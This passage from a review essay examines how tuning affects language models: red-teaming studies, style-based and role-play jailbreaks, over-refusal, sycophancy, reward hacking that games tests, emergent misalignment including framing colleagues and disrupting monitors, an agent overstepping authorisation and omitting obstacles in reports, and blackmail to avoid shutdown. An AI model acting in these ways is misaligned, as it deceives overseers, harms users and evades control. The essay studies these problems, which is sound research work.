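When asked to produce random numbers, the tuned models chose 7 too often. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, some tuned models became almost fully predictable in certain situations, which an opponent can exploit. For example, if a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter.

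The reweighting formula may explain why this happens. Suppose a base model picks each number from 1 to 10 with a probability of 10%, and the reward model scores "7" just 0.2 higher than the rest, perhaps because it looks more random to people. With a penalty setting of β = 0.1, ideal RLHF multiplies the relative probability of "7" by e², or about 7.4, so the model would choose it 45% of the time. Scoring each answer separately would not reveal this unintended shift, because 7 is a valid answer.

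Tuned models tended to write more pleasant poems, and base models more original ones. West and Potts also found that models with better results on common benchmarks tended to do worse on their tasks. Whether this counts against tuning depends on the use. A novelist looking for an unexpected image, or a researcher simulating the range of opinion in a population, may well want the base model, but variety doesn't help someone who wants to know how to descale a kettle.

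Some of the lost variety may also be recoverable. A user can ask a tuned model for ten ideas in one answer. Lake and colleagues found that tuned models often combine in one long answer what a base model spreads over several.

The main comparisons rank the models as follows:

| Score | Which model comes out ahead | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, single request | Near-tie for some 2023 base models with URIAL, tuned model for most later ones | Polished style, completeness and, without a correction, length |
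| Tool use in a set format (ContractBench) | Tuned model, or a tie at zero | Using the call format, then patience and exact copying |
| Yes/no labels in a shared format | Tuned model by a little on average, base model for Qwen2.5 32B | Agreement with other tuned models |
| Mathematics, one attempt | Tuned model | Reliability |
| Mathematics, one answer from improved sampling | Near-tie | Answers that the base model already finds probable |
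| Mathematics, best of many attempts | Often the base model | A correct answer anywhere among the attempts |
| Random numbers, games and original poems | Base model | Unpredictability |

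## Refusing harm, and the harms tuning can bring

Most of the scores so far measure assistant behaviour. Researchers usually measure values and safety by the share of harmful requests that a model declines. On the larger Llama 2, the URIAL prompt looked nearly as good as tuning by that measure.

URIAL's 200 harmful requests came from a fixed list, so they only measure how a model responds to people who don't try again after a refusal. Someone who really wants a harmful answer will change the request and retry. A model that declines 98% of such requests would fail on only about 4 of the 200. But a person who makes 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if each attempt has the same chance of success. Determined people probably do better than that, since they learn from the attempts that fail.

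### Four kinds of model under attack

Testers who try to make a model misbehave are called a red team. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic compared prompting with tuning this way in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They hired 324 American crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and get it to say something bad. The workers did not know which model they had. At every turn they saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one. The study collected 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, in four versions:

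| Version | What the team did to the base model | Harmlessness score as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation, to get it to hold a dialogue | Flat |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Flat |
| Best of 16 | Drew 16 answers from the prompted model and kept the 2 that a preference model ranked least harmful | Flat, but high at every size |
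| RLHF | Reinforcement learning towards the same preference model's scores | Rises, and equals best of 16 at 52 billion |

The harmlessness score also comes from a preference model, which graded every answer in a conversation. The team kept the worst grade.

The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had reduced toxic text in earlier tests by Askell and colleagues, especially in the largest model. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentence openings in those tests were less adversarial than a live conversation. This result is a serious reason for caution about URIAL's safety grades. URIAL might do better against live attacks because it includes written rules and an example of a refusal, which Anthropic's prompt lacked, but a good grade on a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence of that.

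The result for RLHF is less clear than the table suggests. Larger RLHF models may well have been harder to attack, but only one of the two measures supports this. Their harmlessness scores rose with size, but the RLHF models had been trained to get high scores of exactly this kind. The attackers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. These ratings are not very reliable either. When three reviewers read a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the attacker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

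Best of 16 did well on both measures. It is a decoding method, so sceptics of tuning can fairly count it as evidence for their view. To see why it works, suppose that half of a model's answers to some request are harmful and that the preference model ranks answers perfectly. Two answers drawn at random include a harmful one 75% of the time. A harmful answer is among the best 2 of 16 only if at least 15 are harmful, which happens about once in 4,000 times. But if an attacker finds wording that makes 90% of the answers harmful, that chance rises to 51%.

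The method still depended on training, because the preference model was a base model that the team had fine-tuned on the attackers' choices between pairs of answers. Both effective versions used those human judgments, one while answering and the other during training. The prompt, which failed, contained no such judgments about attacks.

Best of 16 also tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers. None of the versions was safe in absolute terms. In informal tests, Anthropic's researchers could get harmful output from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character. That attack exploits the model's helpfulness, which tuning had strengthened.

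### Harmless wording that weakens refusals

Recent safety studies mostly compare tuned models with each other, so they provide little evidence about how safe a prompted base model from 2025 would be. They do show how uneven the protection from tuning is.

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests from seven existing tests and separated the harmful core of each from the wording around it, such as an instruction to write a list. They then sent 36 tuned models both the full requests and the cores alone. Of these models, 32 gave harmful answers more often to the full requests. Part of the difference may arise because a bare phrase isn't clearly a request, so a model may reply with a definition or a question. But the size of the effect had no significant correlation with the model's size or release date, which is slight evidence against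 expecting the problem to disappear as models improve.

A second experiment avoids that objection. The team took the already tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned it further on 1,000 harmless requests and answers, in several styles. Training on lists made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists, and training on poems did the same for poems. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model learns to associate the style with harmless intent. If so, the superficial alignment hypothesis is partly right about tuning, which is bad for safety because anyone can copy a style.

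Adding a small amount of safety data in the same styles preserved the refusals. A developer who fine-tunes a model for recipes should therefore include some harmful requests in the form of recipes, paired with refusals.

### Refusing and agreeing too readily

A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests. Even a low rate of over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, can account for most of a model's refusals. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. About 91% of its refusals are then mistakes. Ganguli and colleagues had encountered over-refusal in training, so they trained their preference model to predict helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

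Further tuning can weaken a model's alignment. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models trained to write out their reasoning with matched ordinary tuned models. It groups the reasoning models by training method: SFT on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning, or imitation of a stronger model. SFT did the most damage, sharply lowering accuracy on harmless requests and greatly increasing refusals of them. It also made safety worse, even when the system prompt explicitly asked for safe behaviour. The groups contain different models, though, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that reasoning training has side effects.

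Llama 2's base models also refused some requests for no good reason. Tuning probably made an existing tendency more regular.

Reasoning training can also weaken refusals that are warranted. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained on harmless mathematics or code began to justify giving harmful answers, for instance by assuming that the user had a good motive. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Backfires*, likewise report that misalignment emerges as reasoning gets stronger.

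Sycophancy is easier to connect to the reward. People tend to like being agreed with, so their ratings can strengthen a habit the base model already has. For example, a model might agree with a wrong claim 30% of the time before RLHF. If raters give agreement slightly more reward than correction, by the penalty setting β, the formula for ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. The model then agrees 54% of the time.

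The best-known case is GPT-4o, which became so flattering after an update that OpenAI had to withdraw the update. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry opinion post, blames training on ratings from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Its writer is a critic who did not witness the training, but the explanation is consistent with how training on ratings works. If the explanation is right, the tuning worked as designed, but the ratings were a bad target.

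### When a model learns to cheat

The most worrying argument against tuning concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. In programming, it might write code that ends the test run early and reports success. Researchers at Anthropic (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported that models that learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests, a pattern called emergent misalignment.

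Outsiders can't repeat that experiment on Anthropic's models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried it with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) by reinforcement learning on programming problems and deliberately left three loopholes in the tests.

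A model can learn from a loophole only if it sometimes finds it. In one version of the experiment, the system prompt included a description of the loopholes and a request not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing the loopholes, then went through a short stage of SFT and then reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, this second version started from the base model. Before reinforcement learning, models trained on the articles hardly ever cheated without encouragement, and models not trained on them never did.

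With the loopholes described in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat at most settings. With the articles alone, both sizes of Olmo did, while GPT-OSS did not. The researchers then ran six tests of misalignment, including one in which a model can frame a colleague and one in which it can disrupt a monitoring system. These are the results for Olmo 3 after the articles and the reinforcement learning:

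| | Average over six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, the 65% result on one test accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the average. The behaviour on that test is alarming, but it hardly amounts to general misalignment.

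The researchers also trained control models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo was significantly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less certain for the smaller Olmo, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. The articles about cheating raised the misalignment scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS before any reinforcement learning. When the team accidentally combined the articles with the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS learned to cheat but became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking appeared consistently but wider misalignment did not.

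The models still cheated when a stronger KL penalty kept them closer to their starting point, but their written reasoning more often went through an honest solution before the cheating answer. The penalty may have preserved how the reasoning looked more than how the models behaved. The team tested this in only a few runs and does not claim a general rule.

### A remedy that asks for the bad behaviour

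Developers can't always close the loopholes, because they don't always know where they are. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose openly asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, for example code that passes the given tests and fails on everything else, then leaving that request out when the model is used. Across four settings, models trained this way learned less of the bad behaviour, with little loss of the skill they were meant to learn.

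Reweighting suggests one reason it might work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model cheats 1% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time when told to cheat, and that training ends with it cheating 99% of the time. Training has to make cheating 99 times as probable with the ordinary prompt but only 1.24 times as probable with the request to cheat, so there is much less change to carry over into normal use. This is consistent with what Wichers and colleagues found, that the best inoculation prompts are those that most strongly bring out the behaviour before training.

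The model may also learn different things about itself, because it is following instructions when it cheats on request but learning to ignore them when it cheats after the system prompt has forbidden it.

The evidence for the remedy is mixed. Anthropic's experiment reportedly gave clear results, but when Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts with the smaller Olmo, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts on two of the tests. They used a KL penalty that may have reduced the effects they were looking for. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave the misalignment in place and hide it until some feature of the context triggers it. A model that has practised cheating in response to certain words could easily have this problem.

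### Reinforcement learning that improved alignment

OpenAI ran a test that bears on whether any long course of reinforcement learning wears away a model's good behaviour, as these experiments might suggest, and mostly found the reverse.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The study trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in a difficult situation, and another on the same number about AIs that choose the misaligned action. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. The study left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

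The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reports that alignment gained before tuning can carry through to the finished model. OpenAI wanted to know whether this also holds for a reasoning model in realistic situations.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On seven tests in chat format, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same in most cases, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The documents therefore had less effect on tests that were less like them.

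Alignment improved during reinforcement learning on six of the seven chat tests; the exception was a blackmail scenario. Multiple-choice scores stayed level or fell slightly in two of the models, and rose and then fell in the one trained on bad examples. Outside the multiple-choice questions, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did.

The scores improved even though the training had no safety stage. A model that reasons better may also be better at noticing which rule applies. A more worrying possibility is that it gets better at working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that models became more sensitive to a grader's preferences as reinforcement learning went on, before any safety training. The paper cites the example of a video game agent trained on levels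 where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run right, which earned full marks until someone moved the coin.

The evidence is stronger that reinforcement learning can improve a model's values if developers train for them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models on realistic situations that call for beneficial traits. They report gains on dozens of tests, including some in fields the training didn't cover, and say the gains lasted under adversarial pressure. This is OpenAI's account of its own method, so it needs independent confirmation. Jagadeesh and colleagues also accept that reinforcement learning can introduce misalignment through reward hacking and deception.

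Together with the British results, this suggests that which behavior is rewarded matters more than the amount of training. Golechha's team left loopholes open on purpose, and the models cheated every time they found them. OpenAI's reasoning training, which nobody had designed to be exploitable, did not make its models generally worse.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of a tuned model falling short comes from OpenAI's main product line. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had broadly deployed. At the end of that month, OpenAI announced that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October.

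Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes continued without asking permission and turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

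The same model was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, an improvement OpenAI also wanted. Jain described a difficult balance between getting an agent to push through obstacles and keeping it within its limits. A login page that the agent has no permission to pass is both an obstacle and a limit, and training that rewards finishing the job also rewards getting past it.

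OpenAI replaced the model within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was coming out and that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's system card (its safety report on the release), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI also adjusted when the new models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that they had become easier to talk out of refusals.

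GPT-6 Astra is not a very reassuring standard. In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute, it took serious actions outside its authorised scope more than four times as often as an earlier OpenAI model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Its reasoning sometimes included a statement that an action was out of scope, and it took the action anyway. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation, which could have made it more likely to take such actions.

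Three explanations fit these events. The tuning may have been insufficient, in which case more of the same should have fixed the problem. It may have been harmful, creating a fault the model would not otherwise have had. Or it may have been misdirected, rewarding completion more effectively than restraint. The trade-off Jain describes fits the third explanation best, and so does the finding that a later version could return to roughly the earlier level. But OpenAI said in September that it still had to investigate the cause of the regression, and an outsider can't determine the cause from press reports and a system card.

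None of this does much to support doing without tuning. A developer would have to replace the agentic training as well as the safety training, and the agentic training makes the product worth having.

### What a base model could show by comparison

The underlying base model would almost certainly stay within its scope on the same tests, because it would never make a valid tool call and so could not make an unauthorised one. Base models scored zero on ContractBench for the same reason.

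Counting violations per completed task is a little fairer. If a prompted base model completes 1% of its tasks and oversteps its authority in 0.2%, while a tuned agent completes 80% and oversteps in 8%, the agent oversteps 40 times as often. But if all the violations happen in completed tasks, they occur in 20% of the base model's successes and 10% of the agent's. Even this comparison is shaky, because the few tasks a base model can finish are probably the easy ones, with fewer obstacles to get around.

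A better experiment would give two copies of one base model the same agentic training and change only the reward. Both copies would earn reward for finishing the task, but the second would also lose reward for going beyond what the user had allowed. If only the first copy oversteps, the reward is the cause, and if both do, the cause is either the agentic training itself or something already present in the base model. The British team's control models, with the loopholes closed, are a small version of this experiment.

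Researchers can measure the base model's own contribution before tuning starts by describing a situation and asking the model to choose between two actions, which requires no tools. OpenAI's three models are a reason not to rely on this measurement too heavily, because they differed clearly when they chose between written options but hardly at all when they had to act.

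## Building alignment into pretraining

Researchers who can measure how a base model chooses between a good and a bad action can also try to change that choice before tuning starts. Predictions that tuning will matter less usually rely on larger models and more text, but a developer can also choose or write some of the text with alignment in mind. If a base model already predicted that AI assistants would be honest, tuning would have less to correct.

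### Labels and rewritten web pages

Early attempts dealt with harmful web text. For example, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), cited in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), conditioned pretraining on human preferences. In this method, the developer labels text by how well it fits those preferences, and the model learns to predict each text given its label.

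Suppose 5% of the replies on a forum are insults. An ordinary base model that continues a thread will write an insult about 5% of the time. If every insult in the training data follows a "bad" label and every other reply follows a "good" label, the model can still predict both kinds, but it will rarely write an insult after "good". The developer then puts the "good" label before every answer. The label works as a one-token prompt whose meaning the model learned during pretraining. Unlike a model that never saw the insults, this one can also recognize them.

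Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined several such methods in SafeLM, a family of models from 2025. They removed some unsafe web text, rewrote some as safer narratives, tagged harmful content with a special token, and added refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data.

Minder and colleagues found that attacks on SafeLM succeeded less often than attacks on their own small models. But SafeLM also refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as those models did. It did worst at choosing actions that fit a written set of principles, although the principles were the testers' own and SafeLM had never trained on them. When the team tuned SafeLM's base model on their own examples, refusals of harmless requests fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. The same pretraining therefore produced an overcautious assistant or a more compliant one, depending on the tuning.

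### Which character answers

Text about AI may matter even when it is not harmful in itself. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the assistant is one of the many characters a model learns to simulate in pretraining, which tuning then brings out and refines. The idea can be written as a sum over characters c:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(answer | c, prompt).

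Pretraining supplies both factors. In the strictest version of the idea, tuning changes only the first, which is how likely the model is to play each character.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a base model, told that it is an AI, plays a sincere helper 60% of the time, an openly hostile character 20% and a two-faced character 20%. The two-faced character is polite in ordinary conversation but betrays its users when the stakes are high. A developer then tunes the model on thousands of polite conversations. The hostile character would almost never write such conversations, so it nearly disappears. The other two are equally likely to write them, so their ratio stays at three to one, and they end up at about 75% and 25%. The chance of betrayal in a high-stakes situation falls from 40% to about 25%, and training on more polite conversations will not lower it further.

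The developer could get below 25% by tuning on situations where the helper and the two-faced machine behave differently, or by changing the mix of characters during pretraining. Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data, which would change that mix.

The strict version probably goes too far, since Marks and colleagues say that tuning also refines the character. Two results from Lu and colleagues fit either version. They found an internal direction in base models that leads towards helpful professionals, and they concluded that tuning ties a model only loosely to the assistant.

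### One per cent of the text

*Alignment Pretraining* is the most direct test of whether pretraining text about AIs affects a model's alignment. Researchers at Geodesic Research pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got ordinary text, and another got the same text with about 9% of the documents removed, including those that mention AI companies, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, or robots doing something bad. Two more models got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face difficult situations and choose the aligned action (for one model) or the misaligned action (for the other).

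The team then measured each model's alignment prior, which is how often the model chooses aligned or misaligned actions before any tuning, when told to act as an AI assistant. Each of the 4,174 questions offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from the evaluators. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

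Finally, the researchers gave all four models the same SFT and DPO and repeated the test. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that had matching synthetic documents:

| Pretraining text | Base model | Tuned | Tuned, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
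| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Adding examples of AIs behaving well to the pretraining data improved alignment far more than removing examples of AIs behaving badly. The researchers suggest that a model trained on almost no text about AIs in high-stakes situations doesn't learn which considerations apply in them. The documents they added often describe an AI that considers a bad action, rejects it, and explains why.

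By the reweighting arithmetic for RLHF, pretraining had already made most of the change needed on these questions. To reduce misaligned choices to 1%, tuning has to change the choice by an average of about 0.78 bits when the base model starts at 45%, but by only 0.09 bits when it starts at 9%.

These questions favour the method, however, because the team wrote an average of about 2,800 aligned documents for each. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. On these, the base model's rate still fell from 40% to 6%, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But the textbook questions have the same form as the first set and cover the same kinds of danger.

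Less similar text worked much less well. Adding stories with a friendly AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, did little to improve the choices in the test. This may be partly because stories include a lot of scenery and plot. The successful documents also had little effect on the results of general personality tests.

The ordinary model's 34% is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. With the same prompt, the standard tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chose misaligned actions 7.7% of the time, slightly less often than Geodesic's best main model. A developer can therefore reach the same score without these documents, though this doesn't prove that tuning alone is enough, because OLMo 2's pretraining also differs.

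The loss in ability was fairly small. Models trained on aligned documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests, although the model trained on them throughout pretraining dropped from 85% to 74% on one set of easy science questions. The team made only one full run per recipe, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Why tuning made the best model slightly worse

Without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, tuning raised the best model's rate of misaligned choices from 9% to 13%. *Alignment Pretraining* attributes this to a mismatch between the synthetic documents and the tuning data. The documents are about AIs that might deceive people or seek power, while the safety examples in the tuning data are mostly about users who ask for something toxic or dangerous.

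Such a mismatch matters because a model can learn to refuse a request for a bomb recipe without learning anything about whether to resist its own shutdown. Meanwhile, it trains on about two million conversations, nearly all on other subjects, and any of them may weaken what it learned from the documents.

A difference in wording may also explain a little of the increase. The questions for base models began by telling the model that it was an AI, while the plain questions for tuned models did not. The tuned model's rate was 12% when it was told that it was an AI assistant, and 9% with the fuller prompt, the same as before tuning. The tuned model could therefore still behave as well as it had before tuning, but it did so less readily.

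Tuning data about deception and power-seeking might have prevented the increase, and might also have helped the ordinary model. The experiment therefore can't show how aligned pretraining compares with tuning aimed at the same dangers. Geodesic's researchers say open datasets for such tuning are lacking.

### Comments in the assistant's own voice

Minder and colleagues point out that documents about good AIs don't demonstrate the assistant's own behaviour. Their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, adds text in the assistant's voice to the pretraining data from the beginning.

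They started from a constitution, a list of 35 principles on topics such as honesty, harm and the use of power. They had another language model, Qwen3.5, read part of a document and write a first-person comment on it in light of the constitution. The comments average 53 tokens, cite the relevant principles and appear at random points in about 10% of the documents. For example, halfway through an advertisement for stolen card numbers, there might be an objection that the cards' owners will lose their money.

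A special marker for the assistant precedes each comment. The team also blocked later tokens from attending to the comment, so the model can't use it to predict the rest of the document. The model therefore learns to write such comments after the marker but doesn't learn that ordinary web pages contain them.

Half of the annotated text was supposed to be harmful, but the program that selected it was not very accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked 975 documents that had received the program's worst score, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% to be benign. So the comments were mostly about ordinary pages. This may not be a problem, since in a smaller experiment, commenting on both harmful and benign documents worked better than commenting on either kind alone.

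The researchers compared models that differed in when the comments appeared:

| Version | Comments in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | None |
| Filtered | None, and no training on documents classed as harmful |
| Early | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | The same comments, only in the final stage |
| Early and late | Throughout, then again in the final stage |

Every version received the same SFT on 300,000 single-turn exchanges. Qwen3.5 had rewritten the answers to express the same character and cite the same constitution.

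Measuring the result was difficult because the models were small. When the team asked them to pick a letter from four options, they chose the first option about 95% of the time, whatever it said. The researchers therefore presented each question in four arrangements, so that every option appeared once in every position, and calculated

score(option) = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄,

where pᵣ is the probability of that option's letter in arrangement r. They counted the option with the highest score as the model's choice. This cancels the preference for the first position and reveals a weak leaning underneath. An ordinary user would not see the leaning, because someone who asked the question once would almost always get the first option.

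By this measure, the early versions followed the constitution best. They also made fewer risky choices in dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Among 16 values, truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the early versions, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the others.

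On the risky dilemmas, the early version beat the late one by about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining, and by 19 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. It beat ordinary pretraining by about 2 and 18 points respectively, so the late comments did not help with these dilemmas.

Minder and colleagues infer that the benefit of starting early grows with the pretraining budget. That may be right, but they compared only two model sizes, and the larger model was also trained on more text and about five times as many annotated documents. The advantage didn't grow on the easier questions about the constitution.

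Resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into harmful answers) followed a different pattern. All the versions with comments did better than those without, but adding comments late worked at least as well as adding them early, so a developer who cares only about refusals would have little reason to start early.

### The tuning has to match

The early version made fewer risky choices only when its SFT examples matched the character from pretraining. When Minder and colleagues tuned the models on the same requests with the original answers, most of the special benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. They call the missing step persona binding, which means connecting the assistant that users talk to with the character in the comments. This makes sense if pretraining teaches many characters, because answers in an unfamiliar voice are weak evidence that the model should play the one who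 wrote the comments.

The team also tested whether anything in the finished assistant came from the comments. They chose five principles and removed every SFT example that cited any of them. After this reduced tuning, the early version still cited the missing principles 21% as often as it did after the full tuning. The ordinary version never cited them, since it had never seen them. Citing a principle is much easier than acting on it under pressure, but the test shows that tuning can bring out something the model learned only in pretraining.

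The benefits weakened when the researchers trained the models further on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset. The early versions kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas, although all the models got worse at both. Refusals declined more. Undisguised harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and 20% to 60% of the time after it, and the early comments gave no clear protection. When the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data, the rate stayed at about 2%.

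Geodesic's models were more stable in a similar test. After further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code, their rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their levels after the earlier tuning, with little of the reversion to pretraining behaviour that other researchers have reported. But when the team trained the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained with aligned documents. *Alignment Pretraining* reports no consistent protection from any of the pretraining recipes.

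### Early or late

The two teams disagree about timing. This matters in practice because a company can add text to the last stage of pretraining in a few days and try again if it doesn't work, but it has to pretrain a new model to test a change at the beginning.

Geodesic's researchers tried adding aligned documents throughout, only during midtraining, or only in a last stretch of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents:

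| When the documents appeared | Base model | Tuned | Tuned, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Last stretch only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Adding the synthetic documents only in the last stretch of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout, and took about a tenth as much synthetic text. Adding them late had an even larger effect on the base model, but most of the difference disappeared during tuning. A very low rate of misalignment before tuning is therefore a poor predictor of how the finished assistant will behave.

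The midtraining result is harder to explain. That model was trained on as much synthetic text as the one given documents in the last stretch, and at an earlier stage, yet it did worse after tuning. With a single run of each, the gap may be partly chance, and a difference of a few points between adding the text early and adding it late would be too small to settle the question.

The experiments also differ in several ways that could account for the disagreement:

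| | Documents about AIs | First-person comments |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | What an AI does in a dilemma, and why | What the assistant thinks of a web page |
| Amount of added text, early against late | About ten times as much | The same |
| SFT answers | Ordinary | Rewritten in the assistant's character |
| Main test | Situations like those in the documents | Dilemmas unlike the commented pages |
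| Late addition, after tuning | Nearly as good as early | Good for refusals, no help on the dilemmas |

The most plausible explanation is the type of test. A model may need only a little recent text to learn what an AI does in a particular sort of dilemma. To learn a general preference for truthfulness from comments on web pages, it has to generalize further, which may take more varied practice. The results for refusals give this explanation some support, because late comments worked well there and refusals are closer to what the comments and safety examples show directly.

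Minder and colleagues' late stage was also unusual. It replaced the normal end of pretraining, and only the comments counted towards the training loss. The models that went through it lost a little general ability. The late stage can't have destroyed the benefit of early comments, because the version with both early and late comments kept it. But a more ordinary late stage might have taught the version with only late comments more. Neither team ran the other's tests on models trained on its own text.

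### What happens with agents and reinforcement learning

Both teams tested which prewritten options small models prefer. Geodesic's models could not reliably use tools or carry out long tasks, so the researchers could not test whether the models would sabotage such tasks. Neither team put its models through the long reinforcement learning that companies now use for reasoning and agents, which can weaken alignment when the rewards are badly chosen.

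OpenAI's experiment with Geodesic's documents comes closest to a test under those conditions. The documents hardly affected how the finished model acted as an agent. But OpenAI added them only during midtraining and used about 340 million tokens, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from earlier or more extensive training.

In the same experiment, documents about misaligned AIs often helped as much as documents about aligned ones, and they helped more on a set of difficult questions about human well-being. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment a more prominent idea for the model, which makes it easier for later training to build on. The persona selection model does not obviously predict this result, because reading about thousands of misaligned AIs should make a misaligned character more likely.

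Geodesic's tuned models showed the same effect. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining chose badly 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. When such documents appeared only at the end, the rate was 42% or 43%. If the idea is right, a model may benefit from learning about bad behaviour early, provided enough training remains for it to learn something better.

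*The persona selection model*, a LessWrong discussion, raises a further doubt about whether models will still behave like characters as reinforcement learning grows. Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories already spend about as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. A model trained mostly to win rewards may no longer have much in common with any character from its pretraining text. Nobody has yet tested early comments under such training.

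### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's published work starts from a failure of its own tuning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier study in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Anthropic found this behavior, among other problems, when it checked the alignment of its Claude 4 models during training.

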